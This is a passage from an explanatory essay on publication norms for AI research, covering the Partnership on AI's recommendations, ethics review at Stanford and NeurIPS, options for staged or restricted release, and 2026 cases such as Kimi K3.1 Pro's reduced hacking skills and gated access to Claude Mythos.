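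Hurley suggests in her PRIM&R post that it may be time to revisit the restriction. A reader who largely agreed with her recalled a discussion at a PRIM&R meeting which suggested that some review board staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. This is a reason for caution, because a board that can block a study for its expected effect on society can also block it for political reasons.

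The Partnership says that countries run institutional review boards (IRBs) very differently, and that extending them to AI would take new regulation and a lot of money. It therefore prefers informal review inside research teams, which it admits is less rigorous than IRB review but considers less burdensome and more flexible. Because informal review is voluntary, the research leaders who care least about consequences are the least likely to do it.

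### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A group at Stanford University got around that problem by making the review a condition of funding. Its Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 with an AI grant programme run by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. Applicants submit a statement with their proposal that describes the risks to society and commits them to specific ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines then questions the applicants, adds risks they missed and asks for better safeguards where needed. According to CASBS, the Stanford research centre that administers the review, the 2021–22 panel included scholars of communication and sociology as well as computer science.

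The researchers receive no money until they finish the process. If no feasible safeguard is enough, the panel explains its objection to the team and informs the funder.

Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and society review*, evaluated the review's first year through surveys and interviews. All the researchers who responded were willing to submit future projects to the review (95% confidence interval 87 to 100%), and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project (37 to 77%). The sample was small, and intervals that wide would fit 15 people out of 26. The researchers were also judging a process that controlled their funding, which may have made them polite. But 42% reported no influence on their design, so politeness cannot explain everything. By the researchers' own account, the review changed something in about half of projects, so it was more than a paperwork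 exercise. The survey could not show whether those changes prevented any harm.

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to a letter from the people who run it, Stanford HAI (2024), to the US National Science Foundation. They had also counted the risks that came up in the institute's projects:

| Risk | Share of projects |
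|---|---|
| Bias | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Worsening of existing inequalities | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Errors by the tool or model | 34% |
| Exclusion of affected communities | 26% |
| User error | 23% |

Deliberate misuse, the fear behind the GPT-2 dispute, came up in most projects. Most of the other risks on the list can arise without a malicious actor, and withholding model weights from the public would not necessarily prevent them. For example, a biased diagnostic tool can do harm when used by the hospital it was designed for. Researchers can often reduce such risks by changing the design or the training data, which is a good reason for early review.

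One case in the letter shows the value and limits of the process. A team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, before the work began, the researchers realised that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicise the intended uses and monitor how people used the tool, but the panel encouraged them to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, but nobody had a ready answer, and the team concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. According to Stanford HAI, they then went back to the panel voluntarily, which led to a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine, published in November 2024. Hadly, in an article for Stanford HAI, reports that the framework includes ways to stop a project whose risks outweigh its benefits.

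Other funders have procedures that a similar review could build on. Under the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*. Applicants filled in a checklist, and for many proposals at least two outside experts then examined the issues. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, sets out the safeguards it expects in biology in its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, updated in June 2026. However, a review tied to grants cannot cover companies that pay for their own research, and those companies build many of the most capable AI systems.

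### Commending people who identify harms

Researchers have good reasons to keep quiet about risks. The Partnership notes that they could lose funding or clients, face a public backlash, or have a paper rejected on ethical grounds. A long review can also let a rival publish first. In its fourth recommendation, the Partnership asks research leaders to publicly support people who point out harms and to treat this as a valuable role. It argues that this also benefits institutions, which may have to withdraw work if they discover a risk late.

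This is the least substantial of the four recommendations. Praise is easy for a manager to give, but it does not restore a lost grant or a lost priority claim, and the Partnership proposes no protection for researchers whose warnings annoy their employers. Elsewhere in the white paper, the Partnership acknowledges recent concerns about corporate influence on papers by industry researchers, and suggests that authors could disclose any edits their company made. Disclosure might encourage candour more than praise would, although the Partnership had not worked out how to enforce it.

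### Lost time, understatement and ideas for attackers

The most common complaint about proposals like these is that they take time. Researchers already struggle to meet conference deadlines, and the Partnership accepts that considering consequences takes time from other work. Its main answer is that the effort should be proportionate, since most papers are incremental and need only a short statement. On its project page, it also suggests that internal reviews should clear low-risk work quickly, because researchers may avoid a process that is too cumbersome. This answer is fairly convincing for authors but less so for small organisations, which may be unable to run the reviews that a large company can. Stanford's researchers were willing to go through the process again, which suggests that they found the burden tolerable, at least when it could lead to a grant.

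A second worry is that authors might play down their achievements, because under the proportionality rule a bigger contribution brings a bigger duty to discuss risks. The Partnership raises this problem but offers no specific remedy. The problem is probably not serious for academic papers, because reviewers judge novelty and significance, and an author who undersells a result to avoid writing a few paragraphs risks rejection.

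Authors have much more to gain by understating the risks. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) notes that impact statements often emphasise benefits, perhaps because authors anticipate how reviewers will react. The Partnership cautions conferences and journals against judging a paper's danger only by the harms its authors list, so that authors do not suffer for being honest. This removes some of the incentive to hide risks, but a frank discussion may still alert reviewers to a danger they would have missed.

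A published list of possible misuses can also be an information hazard. In the face-swapping example, harassers could read the warning meant for detector developers and learn that one profile picture is now enough. How much this matters depends on whether attackers lack ideas or resources. The Partnership on AI raises this question on its project page but does not answer it. For well-known misuses such as fake pornography, attackers hardly need the suggestion. The toxic-chemicals project is more worrying, because few people may have thought of using such a tool to find poisons.

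The Partnership suggests that authors could submit their full discussion of a paper's consequences for review and remove the dangerous parts before publication. This works when a conference or journal reviews the paper, but not for preprints and company blog posts. The Partnership wants authors to discuss consequences there too, and they may have to decide on their own how much is safe to say.

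## What are conferences and journals asked to do?

In its last two recommendations, the Partnership asks conferences and journals to have ordinary peer reviewers judge how well authors have discussed the consequences of their work, and to have a separate panel judge whether the work is too risky to publish in full.

The Partnership on AI had in mind a controversy from May 2020, when a university press release announced that Springer would soon publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. A large group of AI researchers and other experts wrote an open letter asking Springer to rescind its offer to publish the paper and all publishers to refuse similar studies. Springer later said that the paper had only been under consideration for a conference and its proceedings, and had been rejected. A published procedure for handling such papers might have prevented the dispute.

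### Judging the discussion

Peer reviewers already assess whether a paper is valid, new and significant. Under the fifth recommendation, they would also assess its discussion of downstream consequences, including its breadth, depth, relevance and citations, much as they check whether authors know the earlier literature. A poor discussion would count against the paper. Reviewers would tell the authors what was missing, but would not decide whether the risk was acceptable.

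The rule of proportionality applies here too, and the Partnership also asks reviewers to expect more from papers that are close to a sensitive application. It contrasts a new form of gradient descent, the procedure by which most models learn, with a system that predicts people's social and economic behaviour. The new learning procedure has too many possible uses for its authors to say much about any of them, while the prediction system has fewer, many of which could do serious harm.

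The idea comes from Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues' *It's Time to Do Something* (2021, first published in 2018). They wanted reviewers to insist on a rigorous discussion of all reasonable effects, good and bad. Reviewers would start with a lenient test, asking authors to address a relevant harm if the press had covered it significantly. Reviewers and authors would not have to agree on whether an effect was good or bad, as long as the paper discussed it.

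Hecht and colleagues differ from the Partnership on papers likely to do more harm than good. They would still publish them, but would make it harder for researchers who repeatedly choose such projects to get jobs and tenure. This keeps the literature open, but candour could then hurt an author's career instead of the paper's chance of publication, because a future tenure committee could use an author's admission that a project is harmful on balance as evidence.

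### Judging the risk

The sixth recommendation is that experts from several disciplines separately review papers that have been flagged as posing a significant risk but otherwise deserve acceptance. These reviewers would first look for a way to publish the work in some form, for example by redacting parts of it, releasing it in stages or restricting the code to vetted people. The Partnership expects journals and conferences will rarely need to withhold a paper if research teams deal with risks early.

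According to *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019), polls show that most researchers oppose letting reviewers reject a submission over doubts that its findings are socially acceptable. The paper suggests staged or delayed publication instead. Researchers would probably tolerate this better than outright rejection.

An invented example shows how the two reviews might handle one paper. A team builds software that identifies the author of an anonymous online post by comparing it with writing people published under their own names. The software searches 100,000 people and finds the right one 40% of the time, while earlier tools could only choose from a short list of suspects. The team wants to release the paper, the code and the trained model.

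1. **Submission.** The authors say that moderators could use the software to trace harassers, but warn that governments could unmask dissidents without having any suspects. They also report a defence: putting a post through paraphrasing software cuts the success rate to 5%.
2. **Peer review.** The reviewers find the method sound and the discussion specific. One complains that the authors tested only English and don't say whether people who write in other languages are safer, so the authors add a paragraph. The reviewers recommend acceptance without lowering their scores for the danger to dissidents, but one of them flags the paper.
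3. **Risk review.** The panel consists of a security specialist, a human rights lawyer and a journalist who works with anonymous sources. The journalist spots a use that the authors missed: an employer could compare a leaked memo with staff emails to find a whistleblower. The security specialist estimates that a skilled team could rebuild the software from the paper in two months, but that most employers would need the finished model.
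4. **Decision.** The panel wants the paper published, including the defence, because people who post anonymously need to know about it. It asks the authors to keep the trained model private and share the code only with vetted researchers.

The two reviews can have opposite results. This paper does well in peer review but still faces restrictions, while a harmless paper with a careless discussion might do badly in peer review and never reach the panel.

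### Why the Partnership separates the two

One reason is that people who can check an experiment may know little about surveillance or how to prevent it. The programme chairs of NAACL, a language technology conference, came to a similar view in 2021. In *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, they call ethics review highly valuable but very difficult to do well, and say a programme committee is not the best group to ensure that papers meet ethical standards. They wanted as much of the review as possible to happen before submission.

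The other reason is that authors who fear rejection may hide serious risks. The Partnership adds that companies may draw attention to minor problems and away from risks in their core business. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) lists combined review, in which ordinary reviewers are asked to consider ethics, among the ways conferences typically handle ethics.

There is some direct evidence of this fear. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for describing the limitations of machine-learning research, developed with the help of 30 researchers. More than half raised the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One disclosed only a few, to avoid giving reviewers "fuel" to "trash their paper". Another left out limitations that could have harmed society, because other papers did not mention such things. The sample was small, and the study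 was mainly about scientific weaknesses, not downstream consequences. The last researcher was also following custom more than acting out of fear, and that custom could change if discussing such consequences became a normal part of peer review.

Another example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. An author has a good paper with a serious risk that is not obvious. Full publication is worth 10 points to the author, publication with restrictions 8, and rejection 0.

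Under a combined process, the paper has a 60% chance of passing on its science, and reviewers who know about its risk then reject it half the time. An author who discloses the risk can expect 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 points. If the author conceals the risk, reviewers notice it only one time in ten, so the author can expect 0.6 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 10) = 5.7 points.

Under a separate process, peer reviewers give credit for a good discussion, so the candid paper has a 60% chance of passing and the evasive one has a 50% chance. The panel restricts risky papers instead of rejecting them, and it finds half of the concealed risks. Candour now earns an average of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 points, and concealment earns 0.5 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10) = 4.5. Each of the last three rows of the table changes one of these assumptions.

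| Process | Candour | Concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Separate | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Separate, but the panel finds only a tenth of concealed risks | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Separate, but the panel rejects half of the papers it finds risky | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Separate, but peer reviewers give no credit for candour | 4.8 | 5.4 |

A second panel therefore gives authors a reason to be candid only if it investigates for itself, prefers restrictions to rejection, and follows a peer review that rewards honest discussion. The sixth recommendation depends on the fifth because, without that reward, an author would get 4.8 points whether they disclosed a risk or concealed it, even if the panel found every concealed risk.

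*Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by Partnership staff and outside co-authors, suggests that conferences could also make ethics review voluntary for authors at first, which would remove the reason to game it. That may be a good way to learn, but the authors with the most to hide would be the least likely to take part.

### What separation does not fix

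The table's third row suggests that a panel that relies on the authors' own account is not much better than a combined process. The Partnership tells reviewers not to assume that this account contains everything they need, but independent checking is slow. In 2021, NeurIPS did not require its ethics reviewers to read papers in full. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers found it hard to judge a paper's reflection on ethics without reading the whole paper, which was a burden in the short time available.

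Authors also omit risks they have not thought of. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for grants had to list their projects' risks. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Those interviewed said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Better incentives would not have helped them much, but they might have benefited from example statements, which both the paper and the Partnership recommend.

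The panel also sees only the papers that someone sends it. At NeurIPS in 2021, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 for ethics review and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Whether a paper received an ethics review therefore depended heavily on who read it. Bengio and colleagues recommend better guidance for reviewers and a systematic search for papers with common problems.

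Authors may suspect that an ethics flag will hurt their chances. NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers that year and 25.6% of all papers. This does not show that flags caused rejections, because some reviewers flagged papers they merely disliked. Ethics review was also only partly separate from ordinary review. The area chair, who decides on a paper, weighed both kinds of review together, according to Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*.

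### Finding the reviewers

The Partnership acknowledges that its recommendations need people and agreements that the field lacked in 2021. Peer reviewers were already overstretched, and few had the right expertise. The Partnership proposed a database of experts whom conferences, journals and research teams could consult. Its project page describes a broader pool that would include security experts, social scientists, members of affected communities and science fiction writers. The Partnership could choose suitable people for each case and have them sign non-disclosure agreements, so that companies need not fear leaks to competitors.

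Volunteers were less scarce than the Partnership feared. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, and Chen, Mackey and Poland report 396 for 2023 in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*. Matching their skills to the papers was harder. In 2021, 92 of the ethics reviewers knew about bias and fairness, and reviewers had flagged 34 papers for those concerns. Only 13 could assess legal compliance, which was an issue in 28 papers. Pay is another obstacle. Reviewing is often considered part of a researcher's job, but a community organiser may have no employer to pay for the time.

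The project page also suggests a certificate or "stamp of approval" for researchers who follow the pool's advice. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute warned the Partnership that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research. A certificate carries the same risk, especially if companies use it in their marketing.

### Agreeing on levels of risk

The Partnership suggests sorting AI research into levels, each with its own precautions, much as biologists do with biosafety levels for laboratory work. It lists six factors that might put research at a higher level. The table applies them to the invented authorship software.

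| Factor | Does it apply to the authorship software? |
|---|---|
| Makes some activity vastly more scalable | Yes, since it searches 100,000 people instead of a short list |
| Affects vulnerable communities or involves protected characteristics | Yes, it endangers dissidents |
| Is a significant advance in a contentious area | Yes, in surveillance |
| Departs radically from common designs or changes the paradigm | No |
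| Enables the impersonation of humans or human capabilities | Possibly, if it helps someone imitate a writer's style |
| Could infringe human rights or civil liberties, or degrade institutions | Yes |

Four factors clearly apply, but the Partnership does not explain how to use them to set a level. It calls the list incomplete and says that research with these factors needs more scrutiny but is not necessarily bad. Some factors are also very broad. For example, much ordinary chatbot research could count as enabling the impersonation of human capabilities.

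An agreed scale saves people from arguing about each case. According to a summary by NIH (2026), the US medical research agency, current American guidelines require laboratories to immediately report potential exposures at biosafety level 3 or 4, but only overt exposures at level 2. Biology also has rules for extreme cases, such as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which defines two categories of the most dangerous research and prohibits federal funding for them.

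Biosafety levels govern how people handle hazards inside a laboratory. AI research would be harder to classify because assigning it a level would require predicting what strangers will do with a publication. The level could also go out of date as computing gets cheaper.

### An advisory board

The third thing the Partnership says is missing is an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. That board's reversal over the bird flu paper had left its influence in doubt. Begley and Morgan (2014) reported that the board advised on policy and did not approve particular experiments.

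A similar board for AI could usefully write the criteria that conference panels lack, but it could not review papers one by one, because NeurIPS alone received 9,122 submissions in 2021. It would also need some protection from whoever appoints it. Begley and Morgan describe how several members of the biosecurity board learned by email in 2014 that the government had chosen their replacements. A spokeswoman called this routine rotation, but one departing member called it a "bizarre time to eliminate all institutional memory".

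### Who decides what counts as harm?

All of this relies on judgement, and the Partnership accepts that people differ in their values and tolerance for risk, and that cultures have different ethical frameworks. Some ethical concepts are hard to translate, which puts authors at a disadvantage when they must explain themselves in English. In the authorship example, one reviewer might see software that exposes brave dissidents, while another sees software that catches criminals.

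Its main reply is that international law has already settled part of the question. Reviewers could compare a paper's likely effects with the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and identify the vulnerable groups most likely to be harmed. For the authorship software, they would consider the effects on privacy and freedom of expression. A reviewer could then object to unmasking dissidents without relying on personal taste or one country's customs.

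This gives a panel a useful shared list of harms to look for, but no guidance on how likely each harm is or what to do when rights conflict. Privacy and free expression both have legal limits, and a government that wants to unmask an anonymous critic will usually claim that one of those limits applies. Researchers and the public also have an interest in open science.

The Partnership adds that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about which papers are good enough. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that two NeurIPS committees in 2021 disagreed on whether to accept 23% of papers. The NeurIPS figures from Bengio and colleagues imply that pairs of ethics reviewers disagreed on whether there was an ethical issue in about 26% of the flagged papers they both reviewed (42% of 61%). By this rough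 measure, ethical judgements were about as inconsistent as scientific ones.

The same data give less support to the fifth recommendation, which is supposed to involve the easier judgement. In about 35% of those papers (43% of 82%), the two ethics reviewers disagreed about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue.

Inconsistent decisions also matter more when conferences are judging whether a paper is dangerous. If a conference wrongly rejects a good paper, its authors can submit it elsewhere, which usually corrects the error. But authors can also resubmit a dangerous paper until a conference wrongly accepts it. Suppose each conference's panel has a 70% chance of stopping such a paper, and its authors try three conferences. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Conferences could reduce that chance by sharing their criteria and, in confidence,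 their decisions.

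## What are the options between full publication and none?

A conference panel that thinks a paper is too risky to publish in full can still publish part of it. The white paper names redaction, staged release and vetted access to code as ways to do this, but gives little further detail. For most research, the Partnership on AI thinks the responsible course is to publish as widely as possible, so that society benefits and other people can find and study the harms. It reserves redaction and staged release for rare cases in which the risks outweigh the benefits of openness.

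A researcher can combine four choices: when to release the work, to whom, which parts of it, and under what terms. The Partnership on AI hopes these choices will make misuse inconvenient enough to deter some people and allow time to prepare for the rest, though it cites no evidence that they do. It does not expect them to prevent misuse forever. The detailed list of options is on the project page, among resources that the Partnership labels "works-in-progress".

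Much of the list comes from Ovadya and Whittlestone's *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019). Both contributed to the Partnership's project. They sorted the options by content, timing and distribution, and mentioned conditions on use only briefly, as something a team might attach when it grants access. The Partnership made those conditions a separate choice. Ovadya and Whittlestone wanted researchers to stop arguing over "release" or "don't release", which they thought was polarising the field.

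Suppose a university team builds software that copies a person's voice from ten seconds of audio, while earlier tools needed half an hour. The team made it for people who are losing their speech to illness and have only a few old recordings of themselves. But a scammer could take ten seconds from a video online and telephone someone's grandmother. (All the details of this example are invented.)

### When to release it

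The Partnership describes five kinds of timing.

| Option | What the voice team would do | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Wait until software for detecting cloned voices works well enough | With no deadline, a temporary delay can become permanent |
| Staged release | Publish a version that needs five minutes of audio, then the ten-second version | The team has to be able to see misuse of the weaker version |
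| Evented release | Publish once another laboratory is about to publish something similar | The other laboratory may be waiting too, or may keep its plans quiet |
| Timed release | Announce that everything will come out on October 1 | The detection software may not be ready by then |
| Periodic evaluation | Meet every two months to reconsider | Someone has to keep calling the meetings after the students graduate |

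Staged release is the best known of these options because OpenAI used it for GPT-2, but it is probably the hardest for a small team. OpenAI was able to ask several universities to look for misuse between stages. Banks and the police would hear about voice scams long before a speech laboratory did, and victims would rarely know which software the caller had used. The team will therefore learn little between stages unless it arranges for a bank to report suspicious calls.

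A fixed date also commits the team to openness, which should reassure people who suspect that "safety" is an excuse for keeping a valuable method private.

### Who gets it

The team could share the software with trusted colleagues, with experts who might build defences, or with anyone who asks and passes a check. The Partnership on AI also suggests briefing trusted journalists so they report the work accurately. The voice team would probably start with researchers who detect fake audio, then add speech clinics.

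It is hard to decide whom to trust with a sensitive model. Ovadya and Whittlestone complain that researchers who get requests for one often vet the requesters by googling them, which is prone to error. A university email address shows where somebody works but not what they intend to do. Informal circles of trust take less effort, but they favour people who already have the right connections.

The recommendations suggest that people could apply once to be recognised as safe, undergo an audit, and then get access to all material at a given level. This would spare every team from doing its own checks, but somebody would have to pay for the audits, and one mistaken approval would give access to many models instead of one.

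Even with careful vetting, the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of 40 clinics has a 1% chance of leaking the voice model, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With ten clinics it is about 10%. The team can't undo a leak, so it has a good reason to give most clinics something less than the model itself.

### Which parts to release

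A machine-learning project has several parts, and the team can release each one fully, partly or not at all.

- **Findings.** The paper can be more or less detailed. The team could report how well the software works but leave out the training settings. In extreme cases, the Partnership thinks that even announcing a new capability could be dangerous.
- **Data.** A small sample of recordings would let others check the results without being enough to train a rival system.
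- **Model.** The team could publish a smaller version, or one trained on selected data.
- **Code.** Code that trains a model on one graphics processor is less useful to a well-funded attacker than code that runs on hundreds.
- **Access through an interface.** People could send text to the team's server and receive audio back, without ever holding the model.

Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish these parts by whom they help. Anyone can misuse finished software, while models, data and code help people with some technical skill, and the idea alone helps people who had not realised that the thing was possible. Phone scammers already know about voice cloning and mostly lack technical skill, so the voice team should worry much more about releasing a free app than about publishing its paper.

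An interface gives the team the most control, but the controls have to fit the use. The Partnership mentions limiting how often people can call an interface. A patient who speaks through the software needs hundreds of sentences a day, so a cap on sentences would hurt patients more than scammers. A limit of one voice per account would suit patients and hinder anyone who wants to imitate many people. The team could also require users to read out particular phrases, as the voice-cloning company Lyrebird did. That makes it harder to clone someone from an old video, but it would also exclude patients who can no longer speak.

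Withholding parts also has drawbacks. It makes the work harder to reproduce, as GPT-2's critics complained, and the team has to keep paying for a server that patients depend on. The team may also be wrong about which parts are safe. The Partnership imagines an organisation that reviews its work thoroughly, publishes only the pieces it considers harmless, and then sees a student rebuild the whole system from them. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that two pieces of research can each seem harmless but be dangerous in combination, so a team can't rule out this danger by examining only its own work.

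### On what terms

The team can also attach conditions through a licence, a memorandum of understanding or a contract. The Partnership's examples include requiring recipients to use the work only for stated purposes, keep it out of public view, get permission before passing it on, or consult the original researchers before releasing it more widely.

A scammer will ignore these terms, as the Partnership on AI more or less concedes. To enforce them, the team would have to notice the breach, identify who was responsible and sue them, possibly in another country, and few university laboratories have the money or patience for that. But terms can still influence people with something to lose. A call-centre company that wanted to clone its employees' voices without asking them would have lawyers who read the licence, and a clinic that had signed a contract would think harder about where it stored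 the model.

### Putting the four together

In January, the voice team might publish the paper without the training settings and send the model to four laboratories that work on detection, under a contract that forbids them to pass it on. In April, it would open the interface to speech clinics, with one voice per patient. On October 1, it would decide whether to publish the code and the model, and explain its decision either way.

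Making the model public would make the restricted interface and the contracts pointless, so the October decision matters most. The Partnership's page has two questions that suit this decision well. If the team looked back in a year and regretted publishing, what would have happened? And what would have happened if it regretted not publishing?

### Getting credit for unpublished work

Researchers who delay publication over worries about misuse may lose credit for a discovery to someone who publishes first, because they have no way to register it without publishing. The Partnership lists this among the problems it wants to solve, and one of its suggestions is to publish a cryptographic hash of the paper.

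A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to find two files that share a string.

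The Partnership on AI talks of "only releasing the key" once the research is safe to publish, but a hash has no key. Keys belong to encryption, which scrambles a file so that somebody with the right key can recover it. A hash does not contain the paper in any form, so the authors have to publish the paper itself. Done properly, the procedure is:

1. The authors generate a long random string and add it to the end of the finished paper.
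2. They compute the hash of the combined file and publish it somewhere that records the date and that they cannot edit afterwards.
3. They keep an exact copy of the paper and the random string, and show them to nobody.
4. When the paper is safe to release, they publish both. Anyone can then compute the hash and compare it with the one from step 2.

The random string stops people from guessing the hashed text. Suppose the voice team hashed only the sentence "Our system fools listeners N% of the time", with N given to one decimal place. A rival who guessed the wording could hash all 1,001 versions, from 0.0 to 100.0, in less than a second and see which one matched. A random string of 256 bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, which is too many to try. Guessing a whole paper word for word is unrealistic, but without the random string, someone with a leaked copy could hash it to confirm that it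 was genuine.

A match proves that this exact text existed by the time the hash appeared, if the date is reliable. It doesn't prove that the results are correct, that the people who published the hash did the work, or that they were first. Someone could hash a stolen draft. A team could also hash ten papers with conflicting conclusions and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. The authors can also lose their proof by carelessly failing to keep an exact copy, since changing one character changes the hash.

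More importantly, even if a hash settles who had a result first, researchers will go on citing the paper they were able to read. The Partnership also suggests sending the research to a trusted party, such as a journal, that can confirm the date later. An editor who has read the paper can vouch for much more than the date, but this means one more person knows about the unpublished work.

### Delaying a conference paper

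The Partnership also sketches how authors could delay publishing a paper and still benefit from having it accepted. It calls this a rough example and thinks the approach would need coordination across the field.

1. **Warn the reviewers.** The authors add a note to their submission saying that they are reviewing whether to delay publication. They describe that review and ask the reviewers for their opinion.
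2. **Ask for a date.** If the conference or journal accepts the paper and the authors still want a delay, they ask it to hold the paper until a specific day. If it refuses, they can withdraw.
3. **Keep a record.** The authors tell their employers and add the paper to a log of accepted but delayed publications, which they can show to future employers.

The log is the most useful part, because a young researcher looking for a job could use it to show that experts had judged an unpublished paper good enough to publish. The entries would be more credible if the conference confirmed them, since an employer cannot read the paper and would otherwise have to take the applicant's word for it.

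The second step is weaker because a conference that refuses to wait makes authors choose between publishing something they consider dangerous and giving up an acceptance that might have taken a year to earn. Some would persuade themselves that the work was not so dangerous. A conference could avoid this by announcing before the submission deadline that it accepts papers for delayed publication. It would also have to keep those submissions confidential, so it could not post them online during review.

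### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released a language model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after deliberately making it worse at hacking. This is close to the Partnership's idea of publishing a model trained on selected data, although Moonshot applied it to one of the most capable open models. At first, people could use the model only through Moonshot's apps and programming interface. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights by November 4. They were available by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

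*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of the hacking measures. Moonshot noticed that the model got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training went on. The company traced this to security material in the training text and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

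Moonshot then measured the difference using recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the attacker. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds the scores of two other models for comparison.

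| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

The removals lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.2 points it would otherwise have gained over its predecessor. Maier calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests, and releasing a model that scores 81% certainly gives everyone a lot of hacking ability.

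Moonshot had a narrower aim, however. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes its principle that open weights should not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the removals made a difference, at least among these open models, because the unaltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's and the released one did not. An attacker who wanted an open model already had a slightly better one. The principle's weakness is that it depends entirely on what everyone else has released. If every developer stays just behind the leader, each release can look harmless while the ability available to attackers keeps rising.

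Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as organisations with old software that nobody has checked for years. Either way, it had good reason to do its work before November 4, because it could not recall the weights afterwards. Anyone who downloads them can try to train the missing skills back in.

If a developer opens a model's interface before publishing its weights, outsiders can test the model while the developer can still reconsider publishing them. Government testers did this with Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, with the weights due by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the joint British and American evaluation of the model's hacking abilities. Eleven days is a short time for such work, and the testers had no power to stop the release of the weights.

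### Claude Mythos

The American company Anthropic controls who may use similar abilities. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through a verification programme for their field. In late November, Anthropic offered Mythos to verified security teams in the US public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

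This is the "ask for access" option from 2019 on a much larger scale, and it avoids Moonshot's dilemma. Anthropic can leave the model's knowledge of hacking intact, since defenders need it, and make it available to only a few users. It also has the staff to run a verification programme, so it doesn't have to rely on a researcher looking applicants up online. But applicants have to convince Anthropic that their work is beneficial, and everyone else has to trust its judgement.

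Keeping the model on controlled servers also lets somebody switch it off. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to an earlier version, Mythos 5, over national security risks. Two weeks later it partly reversed the order and let more than 100 companies and institutions use the model, as *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 returns as US clears access* (2026) reports. No government could have suspended access to Kimi K3.1 Pro after November 5. The reversal covered only "trusted" American organisations, though, so a European volunteer who maintained software they relied on would still have had no access.

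## Does withholding or staging research reduce misuse?

Withholding a risky result can keep it from less capable attackers for some months, but nobody has measured how much harm this prevents. GPT-2 is still the best-documented case. OpenAI and its partners tested how convincing the model's writing was and how easily software could detect it. They could not test what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February 2019.

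### The case for openness

The main argument for release is still that determined attackers will build the technology themselves, so secrecy mostly hurts everyone else. Anima Anandkumar made this argument against OpenAI. University of Washington researchers made GROVER good at writing fake news so they could study how a propagandist might use AI. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe interviewed one of them for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. The team believed attackers could easily build their own model, defenders needed to understand the attack, and hiding it offered little protection.

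Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published the large language model CTRL, he accepted that such models were dangerous but argued that this made access more important, because researchers need the tools to expose and guard against misuse.

Apart from any effect on security, openness also makes results easier to check and lets outsiders see what a laboratory is working on. Restricting access could leave a few wealthy research groups and countries in control of AI, which is a danger in itself.

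### The case for caution

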